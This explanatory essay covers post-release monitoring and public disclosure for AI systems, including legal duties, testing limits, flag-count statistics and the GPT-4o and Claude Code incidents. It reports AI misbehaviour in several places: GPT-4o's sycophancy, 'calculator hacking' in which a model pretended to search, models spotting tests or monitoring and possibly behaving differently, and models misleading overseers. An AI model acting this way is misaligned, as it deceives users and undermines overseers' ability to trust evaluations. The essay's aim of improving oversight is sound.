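# Monitoring AI systems after release and making the findings public

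## What are monitoring and disclosure duties after release?

Monitoring and disclosure duties after release require the organisations that build, host or use AI systems to measure how a system behaves once people rely on it, report serious failures and sometimes publish part of the findings. Other industries have had such duties for decades. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that government monitoring in other industries finds medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses in products already in use. For AI, the duties are new and patchy. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53 of 2025 each impose some, and companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have made further promises in their own policies.

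A hypothetical online shoe shop uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their orders. The shop buys the chatbot as a service from a software firm, which rents the language model behind it from an AI company. The model runs on a cloud host's machines. Customers have 30 days to return shoes, or a year if the shoes are faulty. The software firm then updates the chatbot to make its answers shorter. After the update, the answers often leave out the exception for faulty goods, and customers whose soles split in the third month read that they are too late for a refund.

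### The model and the system around it

That Tuesday, the software firm changed something other than the model, and much of the law depends on what each is called.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear, consistent distinction between models and systems. They proposed defining a model as a set of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) plus the architecture, which specifies exactly how to compute with them. A system, under their proposal, is one or more models, an interface that takes input and returns output, and the configuration that joins these to any other parts.

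In doubtful cases, they count something as part of the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. Weights meet this test, but the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, does not, because it is only text. A database in which the chatbot looks up the shop's rules belongs to the system but not to the model. Filters that block unwanted questions or answers may or may not be part of the model, since some follow fixed rules and others are trained. AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps using tools and memory, are systems under this definition. The European Commission takes much the same view, reasoning that an agent will usually have some form of interface.

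A system may also contain several models and a router that chooses among them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, from August 2025, described a fast model for most questions, a slower one for hard problems, and a router that picked between them based on the conversation. OpenAI kept training the router on signals from live use, such as users switching models by hand. Two people could therefore ask the same product the same question and get answers from different models, and the share of questions each model answered could change without any change to the models themselves.

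Company documents have followed this shift unevenly. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3, but since GPT-4 it has used the name "system card" for the document that describes a product's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google still used "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document also covers filters in the product around the model.

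Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a problem much like the shoe shop's in the spring of 2026. Users complained for six weeks that its work had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the decline to three unrelated product changes. None of them touched the weights, so monitoring the model alone would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic says one of the changes was a line it added to the system prompt on April 16 to make answers less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, the line hurt code quality, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

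### What counts as release

A system is released, or deployed, when people outside the team that built it start to put it to working use. That point can be hard to identify, because a developer may open a system to a few hundred testers, then to one customer in twenty, then to everybody. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, defines the period after deployment as starting with "at least partial working operation", so release to the first twentieth of customers would be enough. Updates can also spread gradually. Each of the Claude Code changes reached a different group of users on its own schedule, and the combined effect looked like a vague general decline.

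Legislators have mostly tied release to supply. The European Commission's *Article 3* lists the AI Act's definitions, including "placing on the market" and "putting into service". The first means making a system or model available in the Union for the first time. The second covers supplying a system to a first user and a provider's own use of it. A company that builds a hiring tool only for its own HR department can therefore have put it into service without selling it to anyone. Temporary tests under real-world conditions count as neither if they meet the Act's requirements.

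California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), instead defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Under that definition, an AI company whose engineers use an unreleased model all day has not deployed it. The largest developers must still send a state office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Under recital 97 of the EU's Act, which the law firm Mishcon reproduces, the duties for models do not apply to a company's own model used in purely internal processes, so long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and nobody's rights are affected. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

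### Monitoring, reporting and public disclosure

Monitoring means measuring a system while it is in use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the data into three kinds, covering where and how businesses integrate a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what impacts and incidents occur. For the shoe shop's chatbot, these might be the number of shops that run it, the transcripts of its conversations, and the number of customers who gave up a valid claim.

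Reporting means giving the findings to a particular recipient, such as an authority, a business customer or the people affected. Public disclosure means publishing them for anyone to read. People often confuse monitoring, reporting and public disclosure, and a demand for "transparency" can mean any of them, but a legislature can require one without the others.

The AI Act defines a post-market monitoring system as everything a provider does to collect and review experience from use, in order to spot the need for a fix. The definition does not mention publication. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) places the monitoring plan in the provider's technical documentation, which the provider keeps for regulators. California requires developers to report incidents but exempts those reports from its public-records law. It also requires developers to publish a transparency report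 before or at the release of a new model, too early to include findings from monitoring public use.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven choices in designing a reporting scheme, including who reports to whom, whether harm must already have happened, whether reporting is compulsory, and whether reporters can stay anonymous. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, most existing schemes require businesses to report and allow members of the public to do so voluntarily.

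Customer complaints are better thought of as material for monitoring, even though they are also called "reports". Companies depend on them heavily. In a study of generative-AI cloud services cited in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), people rather than automatic monitors raised 38.3% of the incidents. A single complaint is weak evidence, though, and a shopper who reads that she is too late for a refund may not know that the answer is wrong. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes standing channels that pool such experiences over time. Sixty complaints about faulty shoes, all dated after the same Tuesday, would suggest that the update was the cause.

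Even a large number of complaints may not clearly show that a system has a fault. Anthropic started looking into the Claude Code complaints in early March and found them "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". At first, neither its employees' use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the faults.

### Incidents and near misses

The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. A near miss is an event that could have caused an incident but did not. For example, a customer of the shoe shop might get a wrong answer, but a clerk notices and writes to her before she throws the shoes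 away.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts near harms as incidents. The legal triggers for compulsory reporting, "serious incident" in the EU and "critical safety incident" in California, cover narrower lists of events. Sidhu and colleagues also note that there is no settled way to count incidents. If the chatbot misleads 400 customers, a database might record one incident or 400, and that choice would affect any comparison between companies or years.

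The refund advice may not even count as an incident. A customer who loses the price of a pair of shoes has suffered a real loss, arguably a harm to property, but it is very unlikely to count as "serious" harm under the AI Act. Many failures of everyday AI products are probably worth measuring but, like this one, too small for any compulsory report.

### Who owes a duty, and to whom

The AI Act calls the developer a "provider", and the term includes an organisation that has a system built for it and puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. In the example, the AI company is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the chatbot, and the shop is the deployer. If the shop had commissioned the chatbot and run it under its own brand, it could have been a provider as well.

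Cloud hosts are harder to classify because the Act's list of operators has no separate entry for companies that only run other people's models. Yet a host may be able to change what users get, for example by serving a compressed copy of a model to save money. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of how companies disclose changes after release, evaluates hosts as well as developers.

| Party | Could see | Could record | Could report | Could publish |
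|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop (deployer) | Transcripts, complaints and refund claims, but not the new instruction | Wrong answers and the customers who received them | The fault, to the software firm; the correct rule, to those customers | A correction on its help page |
| Software firm (developer of the chatbot) | Its own update; transcripts, if the contract allows | Date and wording of the update; test results before and after | The fault, to every shop that uses the chatbot | A dated list of changes and an account of the error |
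| AI company (developer of the model) | Requests and answers in bulk, without the shop's refund records | Model version, volume of use, alerts from misuse filters | Changes to the model, to the software firm | Notices of new model versions |
| Cloud host | Load, speed and breakdowns, all of them normal | Which version ran, and when | Outages and version changes, to its clients | A service-status page |
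| Customer | One conversation | A screenshot | A complaint, to the shop or a consumer authority | A review |

Even with close monitoring, the AI company would struggle to catch this fault, because a polite, well-formed answer about a 30-day limit looks correct to anyone who does not know the shop's rule. The shop knows the rule but not what caused the fault, so somebody has to compare the shop's complaints with the software firm's record of changes. Sidhu and colleagues argue more generally that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, so detection requires several organisations to monitor.

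These duties can come from laws or from codes of practice, which are less binding. AI law probably requires little of the shop that runs the refund chatbot, because the EU's AI Act doesn't list customer service as a high-risk use, but ordinary consumer law still applies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, calls for monitoring after release, but it covers the AI company and not the shop.

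A company's own promise is usually weaker still. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers and found that six explicitly described monitoring their models' outputs, while the other five were vague about it. Six mentioned a channel for reporting problems. The companies' actual practice may be better or worse than what they have written. A promise can also acquire legal force. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework of this kind for catastrophic risk, comply with it, and not make materially false statements about their compliance.

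Contracts can also set these duties, and they matter most for the shoe shop. Its agreement with the software firm could require the firm to give notice of every update, let the shop test the new version first, and report faults by a deadline. Sun and colleagues do not object to companies dividing responsibilities privately, as long as an identifiable organisation holds each one. If the agreement doesn't cover updates, the shop may have to learn of Tuesday's change from its customers.

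## How does monitoring after release differ from testing before it?

The software firm in the shoe-shop example could have tested its shorter answers before release by putting 200 questions about returns to the new version and asking a clerk to mark the answers. If all 200 had concerned shoes that customers simply didn't like, the update would have passed, because the fault appears only when someone asks about a split sole in the third month. Monitoring after release covers the situations that actually arise, including ones the test's designers didn't think of, provided that somebody records them and can recognise a failure.

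| | Pre-release testing | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the system do, and how does it fail under conditions that testers choose? | What does it do in ordinary use, how often does it fail, and whom does that hurt? |
| Evidence | Scores on standard tasks, deliberate attacks, small trials | Logs, filter alerts, complaints, what happened to users afterwards |
| Timing | Before release, and before an update if the developer chooses | From the first working use until withdrawal |
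| Who holds the data | The developer and any outside testers it invites | Developer, host, deployer and users, each with a part |
| What triggers action | A score beyond a limit set in advance, or a tester's objection | A jump in alerts or complaints, a serious incident, a worse score on a repeated test |
| What can still change | Almost everything, including the decision to release | Instructions, filters, access and model version, but not harm already done |

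The two overlap when a developer tries out an update on a small share of users, who are already relying on the system.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's pre-release checks.

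OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before release. It ran standard test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model to get a feel for it. Safety tests looked mostly for help that the model might give to malicious users, and for bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The test set results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI released it even though some of the experienced staff had said that the model felt slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for a while.

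Its early explanation was that several changes, each helpful alone, had combined badly. One change trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also drew on such ratings, so it was poorly suited to catching flattery.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, after watching early use and feedback, OpenAI had concluded there was a problem. It changed the system prompt late that night as a stopgap and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Through monitoring, OpenAI found in about three days a fault it had missed during weeks of preparation. But conditions were favourable, because the system had a vast number of users, the fault was visible within a single conversation, and an earlier version was ready to restore.

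The episode is weaker evidence that no test could have caught the fault, because developers can build a test for sycophancy once they decide that it matters. OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and conceded that it should have given more weight to the testers' unease. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

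### What testing cannot settle

Some failures are too rare for any practical test to detect. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. The developer can therefore rule out failure rates above about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Statisticians estimate this upper limit with the "rule of three", which sets it at about 3 divided by *n* after *n* tests without a failure.

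In a service that handles 100 million conversations, a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000 means up to 30,000 failures. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure, and would still allow up to 100 failures. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, that whoever marks them spots every failure, and that the tests are independent, which 10,000 rewordings of the same 50 questions would not be.

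Developers can make tests more like real use by building them from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations from which OpenAI had removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next answer. They used automatic graders to count the misbehaviour in those answers and forecast how often the newer model would misbehave after release. Once it was released, they ran the same graders on its real conversations to check the forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

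When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the same categories. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attributed most of their large errors to differences between the simulated setting and the live product.

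Even a perfect simulation can miss rare failures if it includes far fewer conversations than real use. The same paper gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of showing it, while 100 million real conversations would produce around ten cases.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it has also become more common for models to tell tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed before release. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked which came from tests. The copies labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often crude, such as exam-style questions.

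A model that can recognize a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one, but there is some more direct evidence that it may. In tests for scheming and cheating, the model mentioned in its written reasoning that it was under evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations, and a grader more often judged that this thought had affected what the model did. A good score on such a test is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real use. Monitoring real use avoids most of this problem, but perhaps not all of it. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that a model might also behave well because it detects the monitoring.

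People also find new uses for a system after its release. OpenAI admitted after the GPT-4o incident that it had not foreseen how many people would ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Flattery does more harm to someone seeking that kind of advice, such as whether to leave a marriage, than to someone debugging a spreadsheet.

The system itself can also change after release. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes faults in the infrastructure that serves its models. One fault, which began on August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change on August 29 to how Anthropic spread its traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their later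 requests were likely to go there too, so some users were badly affected while others noticed nothing. Testing the model before release could not have found this fault, because it did not exist yet.

A fault may appear only under narrow conditions, as it did with one of the changes behind the Claude Code complaints of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a feature meant to discard the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the tool kept discarding it at every later turn and became forgetful and repetitive. The code had passed human and automated review and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments inside the company then made the bug harder for engineers to find.

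Connections to other tools make faithful testing harder still. How an agent edits files and sends messages depends on the state of those files and accounts at the time. Recreating that state in full may be impossible, and running an unreleased model on the live versions could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. For coding work by OpenAI's own employees, Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had records of the original session, the right version of the code and other aids, a judge model did no better than chance at picking out the real session. This is promising, although a company's own code is easier to reconstruct than the outside world. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues more broadly that an AI product combines models, data, infrastructure and people, and that testing before release cannot fully anticipate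 what the combination will do.

### Why monitoring cannot replace testing

Monitoring after release detects failures only once they have affected someone. That may be tolerable when a model gives a wrong answer about shoes, but not when it might help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule this out. Waiting for evidence from use would have been reckless, and perhaps useless, since anyone planning to make such a weapon has every reason to hide it.

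Testers can deliberately look for dangerous abilities. In red-teaming, people or programs attack a system to find its weak points and adjust their attacks based on what they find. Ordinary users might take years to stumble on the same weaknesses. Finding nothing doesn't prove that a system is safe, especially if the red team had little time or limited access, but if the team does find a problem, the developer can still hold back the release. Developers may not get another chance with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A participant in a NIST workshop called these models "impossible to retract".

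Testing also allows a fair comparison between versions, because a developer can put identical questions to the old one and the new one. In live use, the questions change as well as the model. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more within the life of one release than between successive releases, though changes to system prompts complicated the comparison. Without a baseline from before release, it is hard to tell whether a rising failure rate comes from the model, its instructions or the people using it.

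It is more useful to treat a test result as a prediction that monitoring then checks. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends using what monitoring finds in the next round of requirements, training and tests. It makes developers responsible for watching for drift, a gradual change in how a system performs, and makes the organisations that adopt a clinical tool responsible for checking that it is safe in their daily work. It also warns that keeping their data separate may limit what either group can learn.

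### What each monitoring method can see

Live filters screen requests and answers as they pass and can stop one before it does harm. These filters must be quick, so developers send the conversations flagged by them to slower, more thorough classifiers, while other monitors check stored logs at intervals, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. A filter finds only the kinds of problems its developers prepared it for.

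Later review of logs can reveal patterns that no single exchange shows, such as a user who splits a forbidden request into twenty innocent ones. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent may already have done something harmful by the time anyone examines the record, and that people check only part of what automated monitors flag. Reviewers may also lack permission to read the logs. During the faults of August 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules kept its engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. The OpenAI simulation study left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' products, so its rates cover only part of overall use.

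Privacy-preserving summaries can avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, summarizes what people do with Claude in aggregate, and companies can publish such summaries as usage statistics. They are good at revealing uses that nobody expected. But Rao and colleagues report, citing Clio's developers, that the more a summary protects individuals, the less detail it can give. A summary also cannot establish what users intended or what they did after the conversation. A summary of the refund chatbot's work might record thousands of conversations about returns without showing that the answers were wrong.

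Repeated evaluation means running the same kind of test on the live system repeatedly. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to do this continuously, and outsiders can do it to look for unannounced changes. However, small declines are easy to miss. Suppose a coding tool solves 70% of its tasks, and each weekly run uses 500 fresh ones. By chance alone, the gap between two runs will have a standard deviation of nearly three percentage points, so a real fall of three points is hard to distinguish from chance. To catch a fall of that size four times out of five, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each run would need roughly 3,700 tasks. Reusing the same tasks removes some of the noise, but not the part that comes from the model's randomness. In the Claude Code case, the 3% drop from the new line in the system prompt showed up only in a broader set of tests that Anthropic ran after the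 complaints.

User reports can catch faults that nobody thought to test for. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024 and found that people raised 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automated monitors also had a higher false-alarm rate in generative AI services, at 11.0% compared with 3.8% in the others. People's reports in generative AI services were wrong less often than the monitors, at 6.6%.

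The figure counts Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers as "people". Also, 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, when monitoring is likely to be immature. Among the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, 49.8% involved slow or failing services and 35.7% involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad outputs, including a few in which a content filter had let harmful text through or blocked legitimate requests. The study supports the claim that automated monitoring of AI services lagged behind that of ordinary software, but it does not measure what share of harmful answers users notice.

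Even users who notice a problem may not report it. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues expected only "people who are unhappy" to answer pop-up surveys. In the trial of the GPT-4o update, by contrast, users approved of answers that were bad for them.

In a field study, researchers follow people using a system in its real setting and look at what happens to them. For the shoe shop, a researcher might trace 300 customers who asked about faulty shoes and find out how many got their money back. The software firm and the AI company don't have this information in their logs. But field studies are slow and expensive. One of NIST's participants complained that months can pass before an organisation approves even a study that is exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. By then the developer may have replaced the model.

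### Why a count of flags misleads

The number of conversations a filter flags can be very different from the number that are harmful. For example, a service might have one million conversations, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. If its filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 10,890 conversations, of which 900 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
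|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, about 8%. The filter isn't especially bad, but harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. A company that published the raw count of flags would report 1.09% of conversations as harmful, about eleven times the true rate.

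Anyone who knows the filter's two error rates can work back to the true figure. Subtract the false-flag rate from the share of conversations flagged, then divide by the catch rate minus the false-flag rate:

(0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.00089 ÷ 0.89 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

When harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false-flag rate can make this method's estimate badly wrong. If the company believed that its false-flag rate was 0.9% when it was really 1%, the same calculation would give 0.21%, twice the true rate. If it believed the rate was 1.1%, the result would be slightly below zero. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, warns that conversations suggesting psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the figures the company reports.

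A more reliable method is to have people check random samples. If reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged conversations and found 83 harmful, the company could estimate that about 900 of the 10,890 flags were correct. It would also have to sample the unflagged conversations to find out what the filter missed. This is laborious because only about one in 9,900 of them is harmful, so a reviewer could read 10,000 and find one case or none. A second, more sensitive filter can select doubtful conversations for closer reading, as long as the final estimate corrects for how they were selected.

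Trends in flag counts can be as misleading as totals. If an engineer adjusts the filter and its false-flag rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, the number of flags rises by 46%, from 10,890 to 15,885, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Readers can learn little from a published series of flag counts unless the company also says when it changed the filter and how accurate the filter was before and after.

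### What practitioners told NIST

NIST published its survey of these difficulties in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. Rao and colleagues started with 23 papers and a draft list of monitoring categories, then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first two brought together 33 federal staff and 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 participants. They then followed up citations and participants' suggestions, which brought the total to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The survey is good evidence of what people in the field found difficult in mid-2025, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails. Its quotations come from notes because nobody recorded the sessions.

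The survey divides monitoring into six categories, which the shoe shop's chatbot can illustrate.

| Category | What the shop might want to know |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Are answers about faulty goods still correct after an update? |
| Operational | Does the chatbot stay available and quick during a sale? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand the answers, and do they trust them too much? |
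| Security | Can someone trick it into revealing another customer's order? |
| Compliance | Do its answers respect consumer law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Across all the shops that use it, how many people give up valid claims? |

Companies have long experience with the operational questions from running other software, but basic tools are missing for several of the other questions. Monitoring functionality requires correct answers to compare with the system's own, and in live use these often come late or not at all. Workshop participants also wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds at which a decline should trigger a review. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected them. The main security difficulty highlighted in the survey is detecting a model that deliberately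 misleads its overseers. For large-scale impacts, the survey includes the question of how an incident log could record a harm spread so thinly over thousands of people that no individual case reveals it.

Some problems appeared in all six categories. Participants knew of no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and thorough monitoring costs money that a competitor may not be spending. The survey also describes information sharing as immature. A developer may not learn how people use its model unless the businesses that deploy it monitor this and share their findings. Privacy law and promises to business customers can block the exchange of logs, and some participants did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Several wanted more findings made public. Others noted that much of the information is proprietary and that companies have little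 incentive to report their own incidents.

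## Why publish findings instead of giving them only to a regulator?

A regulator that learns of a fault confidentially can order the company to fix it, and companies are often more open when they expect what they say to stay private. The case for publication therefore depends on what everyone else could do with the findings.

### What other people could do with the findings

Publishing findings would let deployers and users act on them. If the software firm in the shoe-shop example published a dated notice about its faulty refund answers, every shop that uses the chatbot could search its transcripts from that period, and customers who had given up valid claims could try again. Published findings also help people choose between products, which gives developers a commercial reason to improve. Disclosure has had similar effects when the information was simple. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti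 (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, cite a study in which restaurants scored better on inspections, and fewer people caught food-borne diseases, after hygiene ratings became public. In another study they cite, the fattiest salad dressings lost more market share than leaner ones once producers had to disclose nutrition facts. Choosing an AI model is harder, because a buyer needs comparable figures for the particular work the model will do.

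Publishing findings would let outside researchers test a company's claims. A regulator's staff might accept a figure for harmful conversations that an outside statistician would question, for example because the company had left out how often its filter was wrong. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) credit researchers and civil society groups with revealing incidents and misuse, but say that poor access to companies' information limits what they can do. A headline number would not help them much without the method used to produce it.

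If findings are published, other developers could avoid the same fault. In October 1974 United Airlines had an incident that, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, foreshadowed the crash of TWA flight 514 that December. United had shared what it learned only within the company.

Companies can warn each other without telling the public, but a private warning may never reach a small developer whose product has the same flaw. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among AI companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about exploitable flaws, attacks on their models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. How the agreement works in practice is unclear.

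Publishing findings would also let the public judge the regulator. If reports go only to an agency, nobody else can tell whether it acted on them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that regulators may even avoid asking for reports that could reflect badly on them. In medicine, when oversight stayed inside the profession, concerns about excess deaths in children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England went unaddressed for years. The inquiry that followed recommended publishing results for each senior surgeon, according to Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*.

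Finally, a company that expects findings to be published may monitor its products more carefully. The Toxic Release Inventory, a US programme under which large polluters report their emissions, offers some support for this. One study cited by Romanosky and colleagues found that the firms whose share prices fell most after the disclosures later cut their emissions most. However, Stein and colleagues warn that AI companies required to report declined requests and closed accounts may have a reason to detect less misuse. An AI company can keep its count of faults low by not looking for them, which is harder for a factory that already has at least a rough idea of what it emits.

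### What could go wrong, and what might help

Publishing a detailed account of how someone got past a misuse filter would help other attackers do the same. The usual answer in computer security is to delay publication until a fix is ready, but this works less well for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that companies can patch security flaws but find it harder to remove unsafe behaviour from a model that misbehaves only some of the time. In such cases, a company could publish the type of failure and its frequency, and give the exact prompts only to people who need them for testing.

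Companies also worry about trade secrets. Usage figures by industry or region could show competitors where there are gaps in the market, and an account of an agent's failure might reveal which tools the agent uses. Reporting in broad categories, after a delay of a few months, would remove much of the information's commercial value. The public does not necessarily lose when a company loses an advantage, and Stein and colleagues suggest that publishing some of this information could encourage competition.

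Deleting names isn't enough to protect private conversations, because someone who describes a dispute with a landlord in a small town may be easy to recognise from the details. Publishing totals is much safer, unless the groups are tiny. A monthly table by town and topic might contain only one person who asked about addiction, so the company would have to merge or omit small groups. The company could also ask users to donate their conversations, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse, which would bias the sample.

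Fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those details help people prevent the next incident, but they also help plaintiffs and prosecutors. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. People don't always do what they say they would in surveys, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which cites this one, adds that companies afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer records.

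A safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who report in good faith, could make them less afraid to report. But if it is too broad, it could leave injured people without a remedy. Legislators could instead bar courts from using the report itself as evidence, while still letting victims sue and obtain the underlying logs.

Publication can also make the companies that search hardest for faults look worse than the others. Suppose two companies each have one harmful conversation in every thousand. One reviews 100,000 conversations and finds about 100 harmful ones, while the other reviews 1,000 and finds about one. If both publish only the count, the more careful company looks a hundred times worse. Publishing the number of conversations reviewed would correct this, as long as both companies use the same definition of harm and sample in the same way. Romanosky and colleagues describe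 a similar problem with data breaches. The recorded number rises after a state passes a disclosure law, because many breaches are recorded only once firms have to disclose them.

A rise in aviation safety reports can be a good sign if it reflects better reporting, but it can also mean more flying or more danger. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* describes how NASA welcomed a rise of more than half between 2020 and 2023. NASA may be right about the culture, but the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic in 2020, and NASA's own figures show slightly more reports in 2019 than in 2023.

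The last worry is that people will ignore the findings if too many are published. Critics of breach notices have argued that consumers stop paying attention when they receive too many. Companies could put the main findings in a short standard summary and leave the methods and detailed results to a longer document for specialists. An opinion article in Independent Australia proposes a similar register, with standard summaries for the public and fuller confidential reports for regulators. It warns that the register would be a public-relations exercise if it revealed nothing meaningful.

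### Connecting use with harm

Suppose 30 job applicants complain that AI systems rejected them because of their names. A regulator with only the complaints cannot tell whether they involve one product or 30, or whether those products screened 300 applicants or 3 million.

Stein and colleagues argue that governments should answer such questions by collecting and connecting data on integration, use and incidents. In the hiring case, integration data might show that most large employers rely on the same two models, and usage data might show how many applicants those models screen. The number of complaints could then be compared with the number of applicants screened. They call this "interconnected" monitoring, and it also means linking the findings to a remedy, such as a new safeguard or a limit on how a product may be used.

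One proposal is for governments to lead, because companies have little incentive to share information about AI systems after release and outside groups cannot get it. Voluntary requests are flexible, but the most cooperative companies would probably supply most of the data. Compulsory requests would give fuller coverage if officials know enough to ask for the right things. The suggested data include the volume of use by sector, the tools that applications can operate, and how many minutes per month a model is unavailable. The proposal lists a use and a drawback for each.

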